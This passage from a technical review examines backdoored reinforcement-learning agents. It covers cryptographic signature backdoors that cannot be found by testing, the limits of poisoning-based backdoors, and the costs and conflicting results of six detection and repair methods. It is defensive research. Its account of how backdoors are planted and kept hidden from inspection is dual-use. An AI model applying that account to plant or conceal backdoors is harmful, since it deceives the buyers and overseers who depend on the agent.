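The attacks above defeat particular detectors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a much broader result for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can add a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change to it, and the bank cannot find the backdoor by testing the model, whatever tests it chooses.

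The construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds this check to the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original model does.

Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key, so the company can make such an input impractical to find by choosing a longer key.

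A signature backdoor has an enormous number of triggers, since every message has a valid signature. Having many triggers helps the defender with learned backdoors, but not here, because the defender learns nothing from a failed attempt about where the triggers are. Even seeing some valid triggers does not help an outsider make a new one.

### Does the result apply to reinforcement learning agents?

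Goldwasser and colleagues proved their theorem for classifiers, but the reasoning seems to carry over to at least some agents. An agent that picks one of a few actions from its current observation is in effect classifying observations. Suppose a search in a simulator, whether it used PPO, a tree or random guesses, found a trigger for a signature backdoor in such an agent. At some step, the agent must have acted differently from the original policy, so the observation at that step is an input on which the two differ. The search and the simulator together would be an efficient way to find such an input, which the theorem rules out.

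This backdoor could be harder to use than to plant, because the attacker has to get a valid signature into the agent's observation. That is simple if the attacker can set the exact values of some pixels, but a camera on a real robot would blur them. An opponent in a two-player game would have to convey the signature through its body movements, and the physics and the victim's own movements also affect what the victim observes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make their construction tolerate some disturbance, so noise makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. None of the attacks used to test PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse, PolicyGuard or BehaviorGuard uses this kind of backdoor.

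The attacks in those tests mostly teach the agent its trigger through examples, which limits how well the backdoor can be hidden. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can teach a model the rule that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed beyond the defender's reach.

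The same reasoning plausibly covers BACKDOORL, which trains its agent to imitate examples, although Kaneko did not study reinforcement learning agents of this kind. But it gives little help to someone running PolicyCleanse. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger and can inspect the model, whereas PolicyCleanse starts with no examples and has only black-box access. A fixed password is easy to learn from a list of accepted and rejected attempts, but very hard to guess without one. The proof also leaves out backdoors inserted without training data, such as a recent attack cited by Chen and colleagues that writes the backdoor directly into a finished agent's parameters.

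Access to the parameters would help against the basic signature backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network. They also built backdoors that stay hidden even from a defender who has the full network and its training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that those stronger constructions cover only very specific training algorithms, and aims to build similar backdoors for networks whose inner workings the attacker has scrambled. Neither paper shows that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection in every ordinary policy network.

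The theorem also has little bearing on monitors. It applies to a defender who has to produce a trigger, and a monitor doesn't have to, because the attacker supplies one during an attack. The trigger changes the agent's behaviour, and a monitor can detect the change if it is unusual enough. PolicyGuard's success with hard-coded backdoors is relevant because an if-statement that checks for an exact trigger is the closest thing to a signature backdoor that anyone has tested on these agents.

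A clean search result makes the backdoors that the search is good at finding less likely, such as fast-failing ones with smooth triggers, but it gives a buyer almost no evidence about a backdoor that responds only to a secret signature. As one alternative, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, with the supplier proving that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone is enough to plant some of the backdoors they describe. This could work when a buyer rents computing power for a standard algorithm, but it is much harder when the supplier also contributes the expertise and designs the training.

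## What does it cost to neutralise a backdoor, with and without fine-tuning?

A defender can use the triggers a search finds to neutralise the backdoor as well as detect it. PolicyCleanse uses its pseudo-triggers to retrain the agent, and Plan2Cleanse uses its own to recognise an attack in progress. A monitor such as BehaviorGuard finds no triggers, so it has to correct the agent in some other way. Comparing only the resources each method needs for detection therefore undervalues the searches, at least for a defender who wants to keep the agent rather than reject it.

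The defender can fine-tune the agent once, or leave its parameters alone and correct its inputs or actions during play. Fine-tuning requires most of its work before the agent goes into use, whereas correction during play requires some work each time.

### How PolicyCleanse retrains the agent

Guo and colleagues remove a backdoor in three steps:

1. Collect episodes in which a pseudo-trigger made the agent fail.
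2. Replace the agent's action at each step of those episodes with a better one.
3. Retrain the agent to imitate a mixture of the corrected episodes and ordinary ones.

The better action at step n is the first action of the sequence that maximises

Σ γᵗ · R_T(t), summed from t = n onwards

starting from the state the agent was in at the time. This is the agent's normal objective, without the reversed sign that the probing policy uses. Guo and colleagues search for the sequence with a policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, so the second step takes further simulation. A defender with a clean agent for the same game could ask that agent for the better action instead.

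Removing the backdoor takes close to 2 hours per agent with parallel computation, in addition to the probing run. It also needs many more pseudo-triggers than detection does. Repair worked best with about 1,500 for humanoids. Ants needed fewer, and more than 1,000 made the repair worse. Guo and colleagues do not explain the decline, but too many corrected episodes may crowd out normal play in the mixture. They used 10,000 ordinary episodes for ants and 100,000 for the other games, so 1,000 corrected episodes equal 10% of the ordinary ones for an ant, while 1,500 equal only 1.5% for a humanoid.

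A probing policy that has learned a trigger on one seed can repeat it, so collecting 1,500 triggers of 60 steps each could take 90,000 steps, fewer than a full search on a single seed. But they would all start from the same position, and a repair based on one position might not work from others.

Guo and colleagues tested the repaired agents against an opponent that performed the attacker's trigger, which the repair had not used. The agents' win rate still rose substantially, so pseudo-triggers can be good enough for a repair even when they do not match the real one.

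Wang and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning as a remedy in BACKDOORL, and found that it did not remove all of the backdoor behaviour. With the same number of samples, PolicyCleanse's repair, which uses the triggers found by probing, beat that method in every game. The smallest lead was only about 3% in win rate, which would hardly justify hours of probing if it were typical, but tests of two other repair methods suggest that knowing the trigger helps much more than that.

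### How BIRD and SHINE reconstruct the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, look for the trigger in the agent's value function, its learned forecast of future reward. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed Plan2Cleanse.) The value function also learns from the false rewards that an attack such as TrojDRL inserts during training, so it predicts an excellent result whenever the patch is on screen. BIRD makes use of this mistake as follows:

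1. Search for a change to the observation that makes the agent choose actions with the highest predicted value. Penalties favour changes that are small and compact, as a patch would be.
2. Add the change to the observations in a clean environment and measure the reward that the agent really earns.
3. Flag the agent if its real reward collapses.

The test for a collapse is

(reward with the change − reward without it) ÷ largest possible difference ≤ −0.9

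A Trojan agent predicts a high reward but performs badly. A clean agent's predictions are roughly right, so a change that raises its predicted reward should improve its performance or make no difference.

To repair the agent, BIRD first finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and resets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole network with PPO, adding the trigger to some observations and using the true reward. A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour on clean observations close to what it was before. The reset matters because the reconstructed trigger is only approximate. In You Shall Not Pass, the repaired agent won 46.7% of games under attack with the reset and 29.5% without it.

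BIRD needs the policy's parameters, its value function and a clean environment. A supplier may not deliver the value function, and a careful attacker could attach a clean one to a Trojan agent. Chen, Guo and colleagues recognise both problems and discuss ways to adapt the method. It is also less clear why BIRD would work against BACKDOORL, which trains the final agent by imitation, without false rewards that could mislead a value function. In *You Shall Not Pass*, BIRD's detection had an F1 score of 0.667 on five Trojan and five clean agents, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten. (F1 combines the share of Trojan agents caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

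*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from games that the agent has already lost to an attacker. It fits a statistical model that predicts each game's result from its steps, and picks out the steps that contributed most to the defeats. For those steps, it learns a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. The agent was reacting to whatever the mask leaves visible, which is probably the trigger. When the trigger is an opponent's movement, SHINE represents it as a short sequence of the relevant observations, averaged over many games.

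SHINE then retrains the agent with PPO in the environment where the attacks occur. It uses the reconstructed trigger to separate clean observations from poisoned ones, and limits how much the agent's behaviour can change on the clean ones. It needs no clean environment or value function, but it does need the agent's parameters and examples of successful attacks. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a post-mortem defence, and report that 20 lost games are enough to identify the trigger. A buyer therefore can't use SHINE on an agent that nobody has attacked yet, unless a search has supplied the attacks. Pseudo-triggers from PolicyCleanse or Plan2Cleanse could in principle provide these examples, but nobody has published a test of that combination.

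Both papers compare the full repair with ordinary retraining that does not try to identify the trigger. The table shows the percentage of games the agents won under attack.

| Test | Repair | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo, humanoids | Run To Goal, ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | None | 16.5% | 11.2% | 22.5% |
| BIRD | Retraining in a clean environment | 18.4% | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| BIRD | Full method | 46.7% | 25.1% | 43.1% |
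| SHINE | None | 17.9% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| SHINE | Retraining while attacks occur | 27.8% | 23.6% | 37.6% |
| SHINE | Full method | 48.2% | 32.4% | 52.4% |

Retraining in a clean environment did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, because the agent never encountered the trigger. Retraining under attack worked better, since the agent could learn from its defeats, but it also worsened play without the trigger. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate without the trigger fell from 49.8% to 38.4%, compared with 49.5% after the full SHINE repair. These results are better evidence that knowing the trigger helps a repair than PolicyCleanse's 3% margin is.

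Yuan and colleagues also applied SHINE to clean agents, whose win rates in the two-player games changed by less than one percentage point when no trigger was present. A defender who has the parameters and some defeats to learn from could therefore repair every suspect agent without first deciding whether it has a backdoor.

### How Plan2Cleanse replans during play

Plan2Cleanse leaves the agent's parameters alone and overrides individual actions. During detection, it stores the opponent actions that led to a verified trigger, with a region around each one, and marks the states that lead up to the failure as dangerous. When the opponent's action during a real game falls inside one of these regions, the program does the following:

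1. Copy the current state of the game into the simulator.
2. Simulate the next few steps about 500 times. The first simulation uses the agent's own actions. The others add small random changes to its first few actions and then let it continue normally.
3. Add up the agent's reward in each simulation.
4. Play the first action of the best simulation in place of the agent's choice.

The agent's own action is always among the candidates, so a false alarm wastes computation but should rarely make the agent play worse. The program intervenes as soon as an opponent's action resembles one it has seen before, to try to steer the agent away before the trigger is complete. Intervening early is important because every candidate is a slight variation on the Trojan agent's own action. Once the agent has fully switched to its failing policy, there may be no good action close to its own.

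Chen and colleagues report that correcting one action in either robot game takes 2,000 simulated steps, from 500 simulations of 4 steps each. Their list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, which would make it 2,500. In the wireless network, each correction takes only 50 steps, which took 26 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer. Controllers in this kind of network have between 10 milliseconds and a second to respond, so the delay is acceptable for all but the fastest.

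Chen and colleagues give no such timing for the robots. If the simulator ran at 3,300 steps per second, the speed estimated earlier for PolicyCleanse's humanoid runs, one correction would take about 0.6 seconds. A real humanoid that is losing its balance can't wait for the search to finish, as a simulated game can. A physical robot would also need a simulator that reproduces its current position closely enough to plan from. They argue that moderate errors are tolerable because the program only compares short simulations.

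### Replanning compared with fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared replanning with PolicyCleanse's fine-tuning in Run To Goal, against opponents who performed the trigger. Replanning won clearly with humanoids and fine-tuning won with ants:

| Agent facing the trigger | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by PolicyCleanse | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Corrected by Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% | 31.3% |

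The unrepaired Trojan humanoid won 34.7% of its games, compared with 47.0% for a clean humanoid. By the recovery formula used for BehaviorGuard, fine-tuning restored 41% of the lost performance and replanning restored 151%. Removing the backdoor alone could not restore more than 100%. Replanning, which looks a few steps ahead in a simulator, would probably improve a clean humanoid too, so part of the gain is ordinary planning. A fairer control would let the clean humanoid replan as well.

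Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result on ants to subtler, more spread-out trigger behaviour. Looking only about four steps ahead may also contribute. Four steps can be enough to see that a humanoid is about to fall, but even a fast-failing ant takes over 200 steps to lose, so its candidate actions may look almost equally good over four. They found little benefit from looking further ahead, but they tried only fairly short horizons.

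The comparison also gave PolicyCleanse much less data than its developers had used. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 state-action pairs, each recording one step of play. Guo and colleagues used 100,000 ordinary episodes for humanoids, which contain at least 100,000 pairs. The smaller amount was meant to match what replanning uses, which is reasonable for a comparison of efficiency. But it doesn't show how well fine-tuning works with more data, and PolicyCleanse's 39.7% on humanoids may well understate that.

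In the wireless network, replanning brought the average data rate under attack to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second for the less responsive backdoors, close to the clean controller's 12.1. Fine-tuning recovered less, and its shortfall grew as the backdoors became less reliable. PolicyCleanse had also found fewer triggers for those backdoors, which may be why fine-tuning repaired them less well.

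Replanning depends just as much on the search, because the program does nothing when the attacker uses a trigger unlike any it has stored. Fine-tuning might cope better with an unfamiliar trigger, since the network can generalise from examples, whereas a list of dangerous regions cannot. Chen and colleagues did not test either repair on triggers that the search had missed.

### Corrections that need no simulator

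BehaviorGuard's correction takes much less computation than replanning. The defender records ordinary games in advance and notes the most common action at each time step. During play, if the drift score stays above its threshold for five steps in a row, the program starts replacing the agent's action with the recorded one for that time step, with a probability of one half at each step, until the drift subsides. At step 300, for example, the replacement is the agent's most common action at step 300 of the recorded games.

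Yu and colleagues report that the correction works almost perfectly, even though it ignores the current situation. An action that kept a humanoid upright at step 300 of one game could topple it at step 300 of another. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate under attack rose from 18.3% to 47.8%, compared with 48.7% without an attack, and the results in Sumo and in Run To Goal with ants were similar. In Breakout, the corrected agent scored 518 under attack, while the undefended agent scored 445 with no attack. This may be because Atari games vary little from one run to the next, so replaying a list of good actions largely reproduces a good game.

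That explanation doesn't extend to the two-player games, where the opponent changes what happens. As with the drift score, it is also unclear how the method handles continuous actions, which have no obvious "most common" value. Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work, although the three two-player games in their results all use them. Those results need a fuller description before anyone relies on them.

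Waiting for five suspicious steps prevents many false alarms, but it delays the correction. The fastest failures take only ten bad steps in the MuJoCo games and seven in Atari, which would leave the correction about five steps to work in MuJoCo and two in Atari.

Provable Defense (Bharti et al., 2022) corrects the agent's observations instead of its behaviour. The defender collects clean observations and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary, which define a "safe subspace". During play, the program projects each observation onto this subspace before the agent sees it, keeping the part that resembles clean observations and discarding the rest. This should remove most of a patch that never appears in clean frames.

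The defender does not need to know the trigger or read the agent's parameters. But the method cannot stop an adversary-agent trigger, because the trigger is the opponent's movements, which the agent legitimately needs to see. The projection may also discard details that matter for ordinary play, such as a small, fast-moving ball.

The six methods ask for very different things from the defender:

| Method | What it corrects | Needs the parameters? | What else it needs |
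|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | The network | Yes | About 1,000 pseudo-triggers |
| BIRD | The network | Yes | The value function and a clean environment |
| SHINE | The network | Yes | Games lost to an attacker |
| Plan2Cleanse | Actions | No | Known triggers and a simulator during play |
| BehaviorGuard | Actions | No | Action probabilities and recordings of clean games |
| Provable Defense | Observations | No | Clean observations |

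### One-off costs and costs at every use

Yu and colleagues timed four of these methods on single-player Atari games, using an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. They left out PolicyCleanse, which cannot find image patches, and Plan2Cleanse. For each method, they ran the preparation and then had the agent play 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Preparation | Playing 1,000 episodes | Published total | Preparation plus play |
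|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 13.75 minutes | 13.75 minutes | 13.75 minutes |
| BIRD | 12 minutes to reconstruct the trigger, 1.13 hours to fine-tune | 13.76 minutes | 1.32 hours | 1.56 hours |
| SHINE | 4.80 hours to reconstruct the trigger, 1.95 hours to fine-tune | 13.60 minutes | 6.75 hours | 6.98 hours |
| Provable Defense | 0.93 hours | 1.29 hours | 2.22 hours | 2.22 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.81 minutes | 16.22 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

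The published totals include playing time for Provable Defense and BehaviorGuard but not for BIRD and SHINE. The last column includes it for all four, which slightly widens BehaviorGuard's lead. The figure for SHINE may be too high, because Yu and colleagues prepared it with 10,000 episodes, far more than the 20 lost games its developers report needing. PolicyCleanse's removal time of 2 hours is not comparable with these figures, because it was measured on a much older graphics card and in a different kind of game.

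A total over 1,000 episodes also favours methods that do their work during play. A fine-tuned agent has the same network as before and runs at normal speed for as long as anyone uses it. BehaviorGuard slows play by 18% indefinitely, and Provable Defense makes it 5.6 times slower. Fine-tuning becomes the cheaper choice after

(preparation for fine-tuning − preparation for the online method) ÷ extra time per episode

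BIRD takes 79.8 minutes to prepare and BehaviorGuard 18.8, a difference of 61 minutes. BehaviorGuard adds 2.47 minutes per 1,000 episodes, so BIRD catches up after about 25,000 episodes. The other pairs work out as follows:

| Online method | Extra time per 1,000 episodes | BIRD becomes cheaper after | SHINE becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | 2.5 minutes | 25,000 episodes | 156,000 episodes |
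| Provable Defense | 64 minutes | 380 episodes | 5,500 episodes |

Provable Defense is therefore a poor choice for any agent in regular use, at least where the defender has the parameters and could fine-tune instead. Most users would not notice BehaviorGuard's overhead, and the choice between BehaviorGuard and BIRD should depend more on access and reliability than on computing time.

Replanning does most of its computation only when the opponent's action resembles a known trigger. At 2,000 simulated steps per correction, 25 corrections take 50,000 steps, which equals the number of pairs in PolicyCleanse's fine-tuning set. A single attack with BACKDOORL's default 25-step trigger could therefore cancel replanning's advantage over fine-tuning if the program corrected every step of it. Guo and colleagues used a larger data set for humanoids. If its 100,000 episodes lasted 100 steps each (an invented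 length), it would contain 10 million pairs, and replanning would take 5,000 corrections, or 200 such attacks, to reach the same number of steps. Neither comparison includes the simulation that PolicyCleanse needs to find the better actions, which would add to the computation for fine-tuning.

Few agents will face 200 attacks, so replanning may well need less computation over an agent's lifetime. But the agent must do that computation during an attack, when it has the least time to spare. Fine-tuning happens before deployment, where a two-hour delay rarely matters.

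### Where the published results conflict

Chen and colleagues planned to compare Plan2Cleanse with SHINE on Atari games. They used SHINE's official code, matched the experimental settings and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not reproduce the published performance, so they left SHINE out of their results.

Two other papers from 2026 report that SHINE works well, but Guo and Huang's results measure only how well it identifies the steps at which a backdoor is active. Chen and colleagues had trouble with the agent's score after the repair. Both results could be correct if SHINE finds the trigger reliably but its retraining is hard to get right.

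Yu and colleagues contradict the failed replication more directly. In their tests, SHINE had the best score under attack in Breakout and Space Invaders. However, the scores they report for other methods are strangely close to those in earlier papers. The table gives each method's score in Breakout without a trigger, divided by the undefended agent's score. The earlier figures in the first two rows come from the SHINE paper, and the rest come from the BIRD paper.

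| Method | Earlier paper | Ratio | Yu and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 25.35 ÷ 22.33 | 1.135 | 505.5 ÷ 445.3 | 1.135 |
| Retraining without the trigger | 21.82 ÷ 22.33 | 0.977 | 435.1 ÷ 445.3 | 0.977 |
| BIRD | 320 ÷ 298 | 1.074 | 478.2 ÷ 445.3 | 1.074 |
| Provable Defense | 142 ÷ 298 | 0.477 | 212.2 ÷ 445.3 | 0.477 |

The ratios also match in Space Invaders, while in the two-player games the differences match instead. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, SHINE lowers the win rate without a trigger by 0.3 points and BIRD by 4.6, both in the original papers and in the results of Yu and colleagues. Separate experiments on different agents would be very unlikely to agree this closely. Yu and colleagues may have converted published results to the scale of their own agents, although they describe no such step. Most of the scores under attack match less closely, so they may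 come from new runs. Until Yu and colleagues clarify this, their table is weak evidence that anyone outside SHINE's own team has reproduced its repair.

The evidence on Provable Defense conflicts too. In the BIRD paper, it cut the Breakout score without a trigger from 298 to 142, a loss of 52%, and the agent scored about the same under attack. In the Plan2Cleanse experiments, it lowered the Breakout score by only 6% and had the best results of any method under attack in both Breakout and Pong. The BehaviorGuard paper also reports poor scores, but they don't resolve the conflict. They may not be independent evidence, because the defence reduces the score without a trigger by the same proportion as in the BIRD paper.

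Differences in the tests could explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues stopped Breakout after 550 steps and Pong after the first point, and showed the trigger on 20% to 25% of steps. The BIRD experiments showed the trigger on every frame, and their Breakout scores were more than ten times as high, which implies much longer games. A projection that blurs the ball slightly might do little harm over 550 steps but make the agent lose a long game. The attack was also milder in the shorter games, where it lowered the undefended agent's score only from 22.9 to 16.3, so there was less damage to repair.

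In the Plan2Cleanse results, BIRD and Provable Defense each have exactly the same scores with and without the trigger, down to the standard deviations. That could happen if the games were fully repeatable and both methods removed every effect of the patch, but it could also be a copying error in one half of the table. Running Provable Defense on the same Trojan agents at both game lengths would show whether game length explains the disagreement.
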